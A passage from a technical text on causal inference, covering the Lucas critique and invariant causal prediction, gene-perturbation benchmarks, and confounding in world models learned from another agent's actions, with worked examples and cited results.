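With the same shocks, the two theories give the same output in every quarter, so no amount of data from this period could show which is right. The result also holds beyond these simple equations. Sargent explains in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that almost any two series without trends, recorded under a single policy rule, fit a model of each kind. The models may need several past values of money or of surprises, but their residuals are identical.

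The theories imply opposite policies for the bank. If the money equation stays the same whatever the bank does, the bank can cancel the influence of last quarter's output by setting g to −1.2, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0. The table compares this rule with the old one and with the kind Milton Friedman recommended, which ignores output. Persistence is the share of a deviation in output that remains a quarter later.

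| Rule | Persistence, surprise theory | Persistence, money theory | Standard deviation of output, money theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.4 (old rule) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| g = 0 (no response to output) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% |
| g = −1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 60% |

In the surprise theory, people anticipate whatever the rule prescribes, so output has the same persistence and standard deviation under every rule. In the money theory, the last rule makes output unrelated to its own past, so control hides a correlation, as it does with the thermostat.

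An assumption about expectations can seem to settle the question even if the policy rule never changes. In 1967 Robert Solow and James Tobin independently proposed a test of whether expected inflation affects unemployment. Nobody had recorded people's expectations, so both economists represented expected inflation as a weighted sum of past inflation rates, with weights that add up to 1.

Sargent shows how this can go wrong. Suppose inflation is 0.3 times its previous value plus an unpredictable part, and people forecast it accordingly. Suppose also that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, while expected inflation has no effect. A regression of unemployment on current and previous inflation then has coefficients of −1 and 0.3. An analyst who assumes that people's forecasts put a weight of 1 on previous inflation, instead of 0.3, will wrongly conclude that a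 point of expected inflation lowers unemployment by 0.7 points.

### The Lucas critique

In the same year as Sargent's proof, Robert Lucas attacked the use of forecasting models to choose policies. These models consisted largely of equations that described the decisions of households and firms and were fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas argued that such decisions depend on what people expect, and that sensible expectations depend on policy. A new policy will therefore change the equations.

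Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, compares this to American football, where a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough to keep it. A team stuck near its own end almost always kicks the ball away on the fourth down. That habit reliably predicts what the team will do in its next game, unless the league announces that teams will now have six downs.

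In the money theory, a new rule works much like the intervention do(X = x), since only the equation for money changes. In the surprise theory, the new rule also changes people's forecasts. If g moved from 0.4 to −1.2, an analyst whose model left out expectations would see the coefficient of last quarter's output, with money held fixed, rise from 0.6 to 1.4.

Good forecasts don't answer this objection, because the two theories forecast equally well until the policy rule changes. Lucas also observed that forecasters often refitted their equations and adjusted them to offset recent errors. This improved the next few forecasts but gave no reason to trust a simulation of an untried policy.

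The errors can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms expected each tax change to be permanent. But governments often offer a temporary credit to fight a recession, which gives firms a reason to buy now instead of next year. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a somewhat smaller ratio if they take longer.

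Sargent reports that standard models from the late 1960s failed to predict the effects of the large deficits and rapid money creation of the 1970s. The critique would lead us to expect this failure, but oil prices also rose steeply in that decade, so changed expectations may not fully explain it.

The problem also arises in macroeconomic models later than those of the 1970s. Beyer and Farmer (2008), in *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, give a procedure for constructing models equivalent to a given one. They use it to show that the standard new-Keynesian model has a rival that fits equally well under any single policy regime but implies a different best rule for the bank.

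### What a second regime can show

Sargent concluded that economists need data from periods or countries with different policy rules. They can then check which equation stays the same. In the example, these are the coefficients of last quarter's output before and after the change of g from 0.4 to −1.2:

| Regression | Old rule | New rule, surprise theory | New rule, money theory |
|---|---|---|---|
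| Output on last quarter's output alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output on last quarter's output and money | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

In *A little bit of evidence on the natural rate hypothesis* (1978), Sargent and Salih Neftci tried this with American data. They found that the rule for money changed after 1929 and again in 1965, and tested whether each theory's equation had stayed the same. A low p-value is evidence that the equation changed.

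| Change of rule | p-value, money equation | p-value, surprise equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 (quarterly output) | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| 1929 (monthly industrial production) | 0.008 | 0.076 |

At the 5% level, the tests reject a stable money equation both times but don't reject a stable surprise equation. The p-values for the surprise equation, 0.062 and 0.076, are only just above the threshold, so both equations may have changed. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular".

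Comparisons like this depend on three assumptions:

- **Nothing else changed.** If the economy's own persistence, λ, happened to fall from 0.8 to 0 when the bank adopted its new rule, the surprise theory would fit the new data as well as the money theory does. A comparison across 1929 is especially open to this doubt, because the Great Depression changed much more than monetary policy.
- **People understood the new rule.** Suppose they went on expecting m(t) to be 0.4y(t−1). In the surprise theory, persistence would then be 0.8 + 0.5 × (−1.2 − 0.4) = 0, exactly as in the money theory. The two theories make different predictions only once people's expectations have caught up.
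- **The effect of a surprise, β, does not itself depend on policy.** In a model of Lucas's, sellers see the price in their own market but can't tell whether a rise reflects demand for their product or general inflation. They respond less if general prices are usually volatile. A rule that made money more erratic would therefore reduce β.

*Identifying the monetary transmission mechanism using structural breaks* (Beyer and Farmer, 2003) uses changes in policy to estimate part of a model of the American economy. Beyer and Farmer fitted a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables, and found that its coefficients were unstable. They could attribute all the instability to changes in the policy rule, and the other parameters they recovered did not vary with policy. Those parameters describe how people respond to expected future conditions, so Beyer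 and Farmer argue that the Lucas critique does not apply to their estimates.

Even if the rule never changes, an economist could also distinguish the theories by using records of departures from it that the bank announced in advance. In the example, both theories predict that one unexpected unit of money raises output by 0.5. If the bank announces the extra unit a quarter ahead, the money theory still predicts a rise of 0.5, but the surprise theory predicts no effect.

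Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) argue that, under weak assumptions about the economy's structure, knowing the effects of monetary shocks is enough to evaluate other policies. But existing studies mostly measure the effects of shocks to short-term interest rates. Those estimates are enough to evaluate near-term policy changes, but economists still need a model to extrapolate to shocks at longer horizons when predicting the effects of more persistent changes.

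### Invariant causal prediction

Sargent had two candidate equations and looked for the one that stayed the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a general method, which they call invariant causal prediction, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The analyst chooses a target variable Y, a list of possible causes, and data from two or more environments, such as policy regimes, countries or experimental conditions. In its linear form, the method has three steps:

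1. For every set of possible causes, including the empty set, test whether a regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in every environment.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all of these sets.

The direct causes of Y are an invariant set if no environment changes the mechanism that produces Y and there are no latent confounders. Other sets may also be invariant, by chance or because the environments are too similar, so the method takes the intersection of all the invariant sets. If these are {A, B} and {A, C}, it returns only A.

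If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable reported is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes passes its own test with probability at least 95%, and whenever it does, the intersection of all the sets that pass can't contain anything outside it. The guarantee holds however many other sets are tested, and it doesn't require faithfulness. The analyst also doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments or why.

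We can try the method on output, with last quarter's output and money as the possible causes and the two rules as environments. The published tests assume independent observations, which successive quarters are not, so suppose we have unlimited data and can compare the distributions exactly. Let ε and u each have variance 1. If the money theory is true, three of the four sets fail:

| Set of predictors | Old rule | New rule | Invariant? |
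|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance of output 3.47 | variance of output 1.25 | no |
| Last quarter's output | coefficient 0.8 | coefficient 0 | no |
| Money | coefficient 1.04 | coefficient 0.18 | no |
| Both | coefficients 0.6 and 0.5 | coefficients 0.6 and 0.5 | yes |

The method correctly identifies both causes. If the surprise theory is true, a regression on last quarter's output alone is invariant, but so is a regression on no variables, because the new rule does not change the distribution of output. The intersection of the invariant sets is therefore empty, and the method returns no causes, even though last quarter's output is one.

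This caution is the method's main drawback. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the method never identifies a cause from passive data collected under a single regime. It can also miss causes whose effects cancel. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y := X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ := −X₂ + noise, where the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution. Setting X₂ to 0 in one experiment and X₃ to 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the method again reports no causes.

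Peters and colleagues compared the method with several others in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. It kept its rate of false reports to 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But it recovered the exact set of causes most often in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, the method for linear equations with non-Gaussian noise.

The requirement that no environment acts directly on the target is the hardest to check in economic data. A banking crisis that cuts output just as the central bank changes its rule would violate it. Often no set of variables will then pass the test, and the method identifies no causes, but a wrong set can pass by accident. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the variables reported when a wrong set passes are still likely to be at least indirect causes of the target. They also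 suggest that an analyst who believes only a few environments affected the target directly could accept a set if it is invariant in all the others.

When there may be hidden common causes, the analyst needs a weaker test: look for coefficients that give the residuals the same distribution in every environment, but allow the residuals to depend on the predictors. The environment can then serve as an instrument, like the random assignment in the cholestyramine trial, if it meets the same conditions. Ordinary regression can't find these coefficients, and searching all possible values quickly becomes impractical as the number of predictors grows.

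Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify. Peters and colleagues proved that, for linear models with normal noise and no latent confounders, the method finds every direct cause, given enough data, if each variable other than the target has an experiment that sets it alone to a value different from its usual mean. A central bank's history contains no experiments like these, but biologists can come much closer by perturbing genes one at a time.

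## Gene perturbation in human cells and the value of experiments

Biologists can now use CRISPR, a gene-editing system guided to its target by a short piece of RNA, to turn down chosen genes in human cells, usually one gene per cell. They then count the RNA molecules that thousands of genes produce in each cell. One study can cover hundreds of target genes. In the first large comparison, methods that used data from these experiments did no better than methods that ignored it, even though the experiments should, in theory, settle many questions about which gene affects which.

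### What an experiment settles

Setting a gene X at random removes the arrows into X, as in the exercise trial. When a line joins X to another gene, the arrow points away from X if the two still vary together and towards X if they don't. The experiment therefore shows the direction of every line at X.

In the yeast case, the chain X — Z — Y stood for three graphs. They keep different lines when someone sets X or Z:

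| Graph | Lines left after setting X | Lines left after setting Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | X — Z and Z — Y | Z — Y |
| X ← Z → Y | Z — Y | X — Z and Z — Y |
| X ← Z ← Y | Z — Y | X — Z |

Setting X can confirm or rule out the first graph but cannot tell the other two apart. Setting Z distinguishes all three, so a biologist who can run only one experiment should choose Z.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) generalized this idea in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*. Two graphs are interventionally equivalent for a given list of experiments if they allow the same combinations of distributions across the whole list. This holds exactly when the graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures and, for each experiment, their skeletons still match after we delete the arrows into the variables it sets. Each experiment can therefore split a Markov equivalence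 class into smaller ones.

The theorem requires each variable to be unperturbed in at least one data set. Data from unperturbed cells meet this requirement for all the variables. If the only data came from experiments that set X, an arrow from Y to X would look the same as no arrow.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph of N variables. They assumed no latent confounders, no loops, and samples large enough to reveal every independence. Each experiment sets some variables independently at random and leaves the rest alone. What it shows about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it sets:

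- **One:** whether an arrow runs from that variable to the other.
- **Neither:** whether an arrow joins them, but not always which way it points.
- **Both:** nothing about the pair.

In the worst case, determining the causal relation between two variables requires one experiment that sets only one of them and another that sets neither or only the other.

If each experiment can set only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. Eight genes therefore need seven experiments. If an experiment can set any number of variables, log₂N + 1 experiments are enough (rounded down), which makes four for eight genes. We can construct these four by numbering the genes from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111:

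| Experiment | Genes set | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | first digit is 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | second digit is 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | third digit is 1 |
| 4 | none | |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, one of the first three experiments sets just one of the two genes. But all three set gene 7, so the fourth is needed to find which genes affect it. For example, if gene 7 has no direct effect on gene 0 but undisturbed cells show a line between them, the arrow must run from 0 to 7. Three experiments would be enough for the other seven genes alone.

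An experimenter who can set at most two of the eight genes at a time needs five experiments. For 1,000 genes, it takes 999 experiments that each set a single gene, or ten if there is no limit on how many genes an experiment can set. But most of those ten would have to set about half the genes independently in the same cell, which is hardly practical.

These figures are for the worst case, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. The three-gene chain needed only one experiment in addition to the undisturbed data. If there may be latent confounders, setting one variable at a time can take N experiments for N variables. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that 2 log₂N experiments are always enough if each can set several variables at once, which would mean six experiments for eight genes.

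### Imprecise interventions and unknown targets

CRISPR often reduces a gene's activity without fixing its level, so the gene's usual causes may still influence it. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) covers such interventions. Its method adds a node to the graph for each experiment, with an arrow to each gene that the experiment targets. Two graphs are equivalent if their enlarged versions have the same skeleton and v-structures.

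Suppose an experiment E targets X, and a line joins X and Z. If the arrow is Z → X, the graph that includes E has a v-structure at X, and the experiment leaves the distribution of Z unchanged. If the arrow is X → Z, there is no v-structure, and the experiment can change Z only through X. According to *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025), imprecise interventions give the same equivalence classes as precise ones, as long as researchers also have data collected without intervention.

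Not knowing the target can be a more serious problem, because CRISPR sometimes cuts the genome in unintended places. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, proved that the equivalence classes stay the same when the targets are unknown, under an extra form of faithfulness which requires that an intervention on a gene change that gene's distribution whichever other genes we condition on.

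Their counterexample has two genes with normally distributed activity. Gene 1 has variance 1, gene 2 has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. A treatment halves the covariance and leaves both variances unchanged. Two explanations fit the data equally well. Gene 1 may affect gene 2, and the treatment acted on gene 2, weakening its response to gene 1 and adding just enough noise to keep its variance at 2. Or gene 2 may affect gene 1, and the treatment acted on gene 1 in the same way.

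If the biologist knew that the treatment had acted on gene 2, the second account would fail. It would require the distribution of gene 1 given gene 2 to stay the same, but the slope of the regression of gene 1 on gene 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

### CausalBench and real gene networks

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, tested how well existing methods use experiments on real cells. They took two data sets from one CRISPR study, on a line of leukaemia cells called K562 and a line of retinal cells called RPE1:

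| | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in total | 162,751 | 162,733 |
| Undisturbed cells | 10,691 | 11,485 |
| Genes perturbed | 622 | 383 |

Each method returns a list of arrows between genes. Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark compares the arrows with measured perturbations, as the yeast test did. It uses the 20% of cells that the methods did not train on, and two main scores:

- **Mean Wasserstein distance.** For each predicted arrow A → B, this measures how far the distribution of B shifts when A is turned down, and then averages over the arrows. A higher score is better.
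- **False omission rate.** Among sampled pairs with no predicted path from A to B, this is the share in which turning down A changes B significantly. A lower score is better.

Methods that used the perturbed cells did no better overall than methods that used only undisturbed ones. Hauser and Bühlmann's algorithm, GIES, did not outperform GES, the version for undisturbed data. GRNBoost, a prediction method that isn't based on causal theory, ranked first on K562. Sortnregress, which sorts variables by their variance, ranked first on RPE1.

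Computing limits may explain some of this. Most of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups and analysed each group separately. A gene in one group could then be a latent confounder for two genes in another. Genes also regulate one another in loops, but most of the methods assume there are no loops.

Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report on a contest to find methods that make better use of the experiments. These are some of the scores on K562, with the contest entries in the first three rows:

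| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| MeanDifference (1,000 arrows) | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| Betterboost | 0.447 | 0.165 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 |
| DCDI-G | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| GIES | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| GRNBoost | 0.133 | 0.126 |

For each perturbed gene, MeanDifference calculates how much the average activity of each other gene differs between the perturbed and undisturbed cells, then lists the gene pairs with the largest differences. Betterboost combines a similar comparison with GRNBoost's predictions. MeanDifference, Betterboost and SparseRC all improved when they had data on more perturbed genes.

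The contest shows that the perturbation data contain useful information, but the scores favour methods that report effects already measured. The test cells come from the same perturbations as the training cells, so a large difference in one set is likely to reappear in the other. MeanDifference gives no information about genes that nobody has perturbed, and it can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes. With only a quarter of the perturbation data, its mean distance fell from 0.590 to 0.401. The mean distance for SparseRC, which fits a linear causal graph, fell less, from 0.357 to 0.291.

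### Predicting perturbations that nobody has tried

Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs to perturb, so biologists would like to predict most of the results. Some hope to do this with foundation models, large neural networks that are trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to a particular task. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of one such model, Geneformer, as saying that it "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics". The earlier cases give reason to doubt this, because many different networks can produce the same patterns in undisturbed cells.

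Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. Their first test used K562 cells in which researchers had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other half. One of the simple rules they competed against adds up the separate effects:

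activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in undisturbed cells,

with activity on a logarithmic scale. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this rule, which had not used any data on pairs.

The additive rule cannot predict interactions, where the effect of perturbing a pair of genes differs from the sum of the two single effects. About 5,000 of the 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene showed an interaction. The networks were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change from undisturbed cells. They mostly predicted that a pair would have less than its additive effect, and rarely identified pairs whose effects reinforced each other. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction for every perturbation.

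A second test measured how well the networks predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None of the networks in this test consistently beat a small linear model or a simple rule that predicted the average result of the training perturbations for every gene.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found a similar result for two of the same networks, GEARS and scGPT. Across all genes, the training average's predictions correlated more strongly with the measured changes than either network's did, by 0.07 and 0.10. On the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were not statistically significant.

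The average does well because turning down different genes often has similar effects on the rest of the cell. But it makes the same prediction for every gene, so a biologist can't use it to choose which one to perturb, even though its average error is lower than the networks'.

### Results under other measures

The choice of measure can change how models rank. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 25 data sets using 24 measures. On genes that the models had not seen perturbed, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was above 0.95 for most data sets. But a model can score well on this measure by predicting the gene activity of an undisturbed cell, because most perturbations leave most genes nearly unchanged.

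A more demanding measure is how well a model identifies the genes that change significantly. PerturbNet, a network that predicts a whole population of cells instead of only their average, produced lists of genes that overlapped with the measured list by a mean of 56%. Most other models failed to recover the changed genes reliably in several data sets. PerturbNet also did best on this measure when two genes were perturbed together, although additive and linear rules often did better on other measures if at least one of the two genes was in the training data. The fine-tuned foundation models tended to predict too little variation between cells.

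In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) again found that a simple method could compete with neural networks. But their task was to predict how a new cell type or species would respond to a treatment already tested on others, so we can infer little from the result about the effects of perturbing unseen genes.

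### Why the gains have been small

One explanation is that data from undisturbed cells don't determine the effects of perturbations, however many cells a model trains on. A result from Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders fits this view. Pretraining on cell atlases gave only a small benefit over random numbers, while a linear model that used perturbation data from another cell line consistently beat every other method. However, that model had data on the effects of turning down the same gene in the other cell line. Its success shows that results can carry over between cell lines, but not how much a model could learn from undisturbed cells.

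None of these benchmarks isolates the cause of the errors. Most of the networks trained on some perturbed cells before the test, so their errors don't measure how much can be learned from undisturbed cells alone. The CausalBench results are even evidence against ambiguity as the main obstacle there. GIES had the data that should reduce the ambiguity and still did not beat GES, so something else must have limited its performance.

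Noise is a likely cause. The K562 data contain only about 240 cells for each perturbed gene, and sequencing misses many of the RNA molecules in a cell. Li and colleagues found that models predicted changes more accurately when the perturbation had a large effect, as we would expect if noise hides the small ones. Labelling errors add to the problem. Wong and colleagues found that some perturbed cells were labelled as unperturbed in a popular version of one data set.

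The number of perturbations may also be too small. DCDI, a neural method for learning causal graphs, improved on the K562 cell line when given data on more perturbed genes. More experiments don't help every method, however, since GIES got worse with more data on the RPE1 cell line. Poor measures explain part of the disagreement between studies, but PerturbNet's lead on one measure doesn't show whether it has learned causes or only which genes tend to respond together.

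A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one on unperturbed cells and the other on an equal number of perturbed cells from the same laboratory, then compare how accurately they predict the effects of perturbing genes that were not perturbed in either training set. Noise and scoring would be the same for both, so a difference in accuracy would show how much the perturbation data had helped.

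## World models trained on another agent's choices

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually given an action. A planner uses it to compare actions before taking one. Many world models learn from records of another agent, such as a person, a robot or an earlier version of the same program. These records include actions, but they are still passive data, like the farmers' records of fumigation, because the recorded agent had its own reasons for acting. A model can therefore predict every recorded outcome correctly and still mislead a planner.

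### A bear in the forest

Suppose an agent walks into a forest and meets a bear. Half the bears are toys and half are real. Hugging a toy earns +1, hugging a real bear earns −3, and running away earns 0. The agent can see which kind of bear it is and hugs only the toys. A world model learns from records of these encounters to predict the reward from the action, but its inputs don't include the kind of bear.

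Every recorded hug earned +1, so the model predicts +1 for hugging. This prediction will hold for any further records of the same agent. But a planner that relies on it and hugs every bear will earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 on average.

The kind of bear is a confounder, because it affects both the recorded action and the reward. If π is the behaviour policy, the rule by which the recorded agent chose its actions, the model learns

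P(reward | hug) = Σ P(kind | hug) P(reward | kind, hug),
where P(kind | hug) = P(kind) π(hug | kind) / P(hug).

The planner needs P(reward | do(hug)), which adjustment gives by replacing P(kind | hug) with P(kind). All the bears in the recorded hugs are toys, but only half the bears in the forest are.

A different forest would produce the same records. Suppose every bear is a toy and the recorded agent tosses a coin to decide whether to hug it. Half the records again show a hug and +1, and half show running away and 0, but in this forest hugging every bear earns +1. One therefore cannot tell from records of actions and rewards alone whether hugging every bear earns +1 or −1.

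*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) identified this problem in world models used for planning, and the example here adapts one from that paper. In the original, the penalty for hugging a real bear is only 0.5, so hugging every bear earns 0.25 on average, and the recorded agent hugs mostly toys instead of only toys. The agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. That is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs every toy and runs from every real bear averages only 0.5 in the forest. A planner whose model predicts nearly +1 for going to the forest and hugging will go there anyway. As in the central bank example, the learned relationship holds only while the policy that produced the data stays the same.

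### Adjusting for what the agent intended

One solution is to give the model everything the recorded agent saw. But to plan several steps ahead, the model would then have to predict all of those observations, which is slow and difficult if they are camera images. Rezende and colleagues study partial models, which predict only part of what the agent observes, such as the reward.

Their solution is a back-door adjustment for a variable z inside the recorded agent, where whatever the agent sees can affect its action only through z. If the agent is a program, researchers can choose such a variable and record it. For example, z can be the action the program intends to take, before it occasionally substitutes a random action to explore.

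Suppose the agent intends to hug toys and run from real bears, but 10% of the time it picks one of the two actions at random, so it does what it intended with probability 0.95. A model without z predicts 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−3) = 0.8 for hugging. In the records, hugging earned +1 when the agent intended to hug and −3 when it intended to run. Each intention occurs half the time, so adjusting for intention gives the correct value, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.

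The adjusted model can also evaluate plans that depend on z, such as following the agent's intention every time, which earns 0.5. If the recorded agent had intended to hug real bears and run from toys, the planner could do the opposite. But the model can't evaluate plans that depend on details missing from z. For example, if the agent's intentions didn't depend on the bears' colour, the model couldn't predict the result of hugging only brown bears.

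The random actions are essential because an agent that hugs only toys never hugs a bear it intended to run from. Its records therefore contain no data for estimating the reward for hugging such a bear.

### Bears, ghosts and a maze

Rezende and colleagues compared models with and without the adjustment in several simulated environments. For the forest without the option of staying at home, they generated 500 random behaviour policies and calculated what each model would learn from unlimited data. The adjusted model's best plan was always at least as good as the behaviour policy, and the value it predicted was always achievable in the real environment. The unadjusted model became more overoptimistic as the behaviour policy improved, because hugging is more strongly correlated with toys under a better policy.

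In another experiment, the recorded agent went to the forest half the time and chose the right action there with probability 0.9. The predicted reward for hugging, based on these records, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85, well above the 0.6 for staying at home. Over 50 runs, policies trained inside the unadjusted model earned less than 0.6 on average, although the model predicted more than 0.6. Policies trained inside the adjusted model earned the optimal 0.6, as that model predicted.

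The problem also appeared in less artificial settings. In a small version of Pac-Man that starts with two ghosts, planning with the unadjusted model earned visibly less than planning with the adjusted one. In a three-dimensional maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right, and the recorded agent had learned to walk towards it, so a recorded left turn usually meant that there was food on the left. When given a fixed series of moves, the unadjusted model predicted food too often, while the adjusted model predicted it about half the time, which was the correct rate.

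Some planners are less affected by the problem. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, did surprisingly well in the forest even with an unadjusted model. It also estimates the average reward that follows its first action. This estimate is correct because no bear has influenced a choice by that point, and it makes the program less likely to enter the forest at all.

### Confounding and missing coverage

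A planner can be misled for two different reasons. The data may be confounded, or they may contain no examples of the action it is considering. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, list both as obstacles to learning the effects of actions from records. The bear example can have either problem, both or neither:

| How the recorded agent chose | Model's inputs | Predicted reward for hugging every bear (true value −1) | Problem |
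|---|---|---|---|
| Hugged only toys | action | +1 | both |
| Hugged 95% of toys and 5% of real bears | action | +0.8 | confounding |
| Hugged only toys | action and kind of bear | not determined by the data | missing coverage |
| Hugged 95% of toys and 5% of real bears | action and kind of bear | −1 | neither |
| Tossed a coin | action | −1 | neither |

In the second row, the records include the painful hugs, but the model gives them too little weight. Recording the kind of bear or the agent's intention would fix this. In the third row, the model has the right inputs, but nobody has hugged a real bear. If rewards must be between −3 and +1, the records only show that the value of hugging every bear is between −1 and +1. Narrowing that range requires either an assumption or data from someone hugging a real bear.

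Confounding cannot arise if the model conditions on everything that influenced the recorded agent's choices, and its predictions are reliable for any action the agent tried often enough in each situation. Randomising the actions also removes confounding, even if the model conditions on very little, but Rezende and colleagues point out that a purely random agent may need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment.

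There are two further exceptions. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions fix the outcome, so a model given both isn't missing any hidden chance event. A partial model can also correctly predict the results of the recorded policy, because the weights it learned are right for that policy.

### Failures that the records cannot explain

When a plan fails, the world model may have been wrong, or the planner may have used a good model badly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that passive records cannot always show how much of the loss each one caused. The idea of their proof can be told with three roads:

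- The first road never leads to a reward.
- The second leads to a reward of 1 with probability p.
- The third always leads to a reward of 1.

The world model wrongly predicts that no road leads to a reward. The planner compares only the first two roads and takes the first if they are tied. It therefore takes the first road every time and earns nothing, when it could have earned a reward of 1.

With a correct model, the same planner would have earned p on average. The model therefore accounts for p of the loss, and the planner, which never considers the third road, accounts for the other 1 − p. But the records are the same for every value of p, however many journeys they cover. No method of estimating the planner's share can keep its average error below 1/2 for every p, and always answering 1/2 does as well in the worst case as any other method.

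The model predicts every recorded outcome perfectly because its prediction for the first road is correct. There is no hidden common cause. The missing information is about the second road, which nobody has tried, and repeated trips along it would reveal p.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of artificial worlds. The two worlds in each pair had the same world model and passive records but differed in the result of one untried action. Without further evidence, attributions of the failure were correct 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. Targeted trials of the untried action raised accuracy to 100%.

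They propose following a model's suggestion only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error for that particular comparison. Over 11,520 decisions in small artificial worlds, this rule cut harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. They also tested a version of the rule on a language model that calls software functions, with a second language model as its world model. On one benchmark, the agent completed 69% of tasks on its own, 23% when it always accepted the world model's revisions, and 78% with the rule. One version of the rule's guarantee requires calibration cases in which the true difference between the two options is known. Passive records don't supply this because they show only one option's result for each decision.

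### Convincing videos and bad plans

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate a video of what would happen after an action. The paper assumes that the effects of actions are identifiable from the data, which sets confounding aside. The models still lead to bad plans when the data contain few examples of the actions a planner needs.

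In their experiments, the recorded policy had a default action and took other actions in a set share of the video clips. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Averaged over four tasks, these were the results for a standard video model:

| Clips with an action other than the default | Regret |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 |

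Kim and colleagues found that the decisions with the most realistic videos were worse than the rest in a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks across a table. The 22% of decisions whose videos scored highest on a standard measure of similarity to real footage had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

Their alternative is a certificate that compares the planner's choice with each fixed action. It takes the predicted gain and subtracts an allowance for error, which is the model's estimated error multiplied by a measure of how far the two choices depart from the recorded behaviour. That measure uses the ratio

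P(planner takes the action) / P(recorded agent took it),

so an action that the planner always takes, but the recorded agent took only 5% of the time, has a weight of 20. In the block-pushing task, 22% of decisions passed, with a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

When only 0.5% of clips departed from the default, neither generating more candidate actions nor reweighting the training data helped. Collecting 300 new clips of the missing actions cut regret in the block-pushing task from 0.73 to 0.29, while 300 more clips from the original policy cut it to 0.38. Choosing clips where the model was most uncertain did no better than collecting more from the original policy. A model can have low uncertainty about wrong predictions for actions it has rarely seen, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which actions are missing from the data.

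The certificate is reliable only if there is no confounding. In the original bear example, the model that omits the kind of bear has no error on held-out records, and the weight for hugging is only 2 because the recorded agent hugged in half its encounters. The predicted gain over running away would be 1, with nothing subtracted for error, so a plan that earns −1 would pass.

### Videos without recorded actions

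Confounding is harder to rule out when world models learn from videos of people. Suppose people grip full cups firmly and empty ones lightly, and the cups are opaque. A model trained on the videos may predict that a light grip will lift any cup, because the people who gripped lightly knew their cups were empty. A robot that relies on this prediction would drop the full ones.

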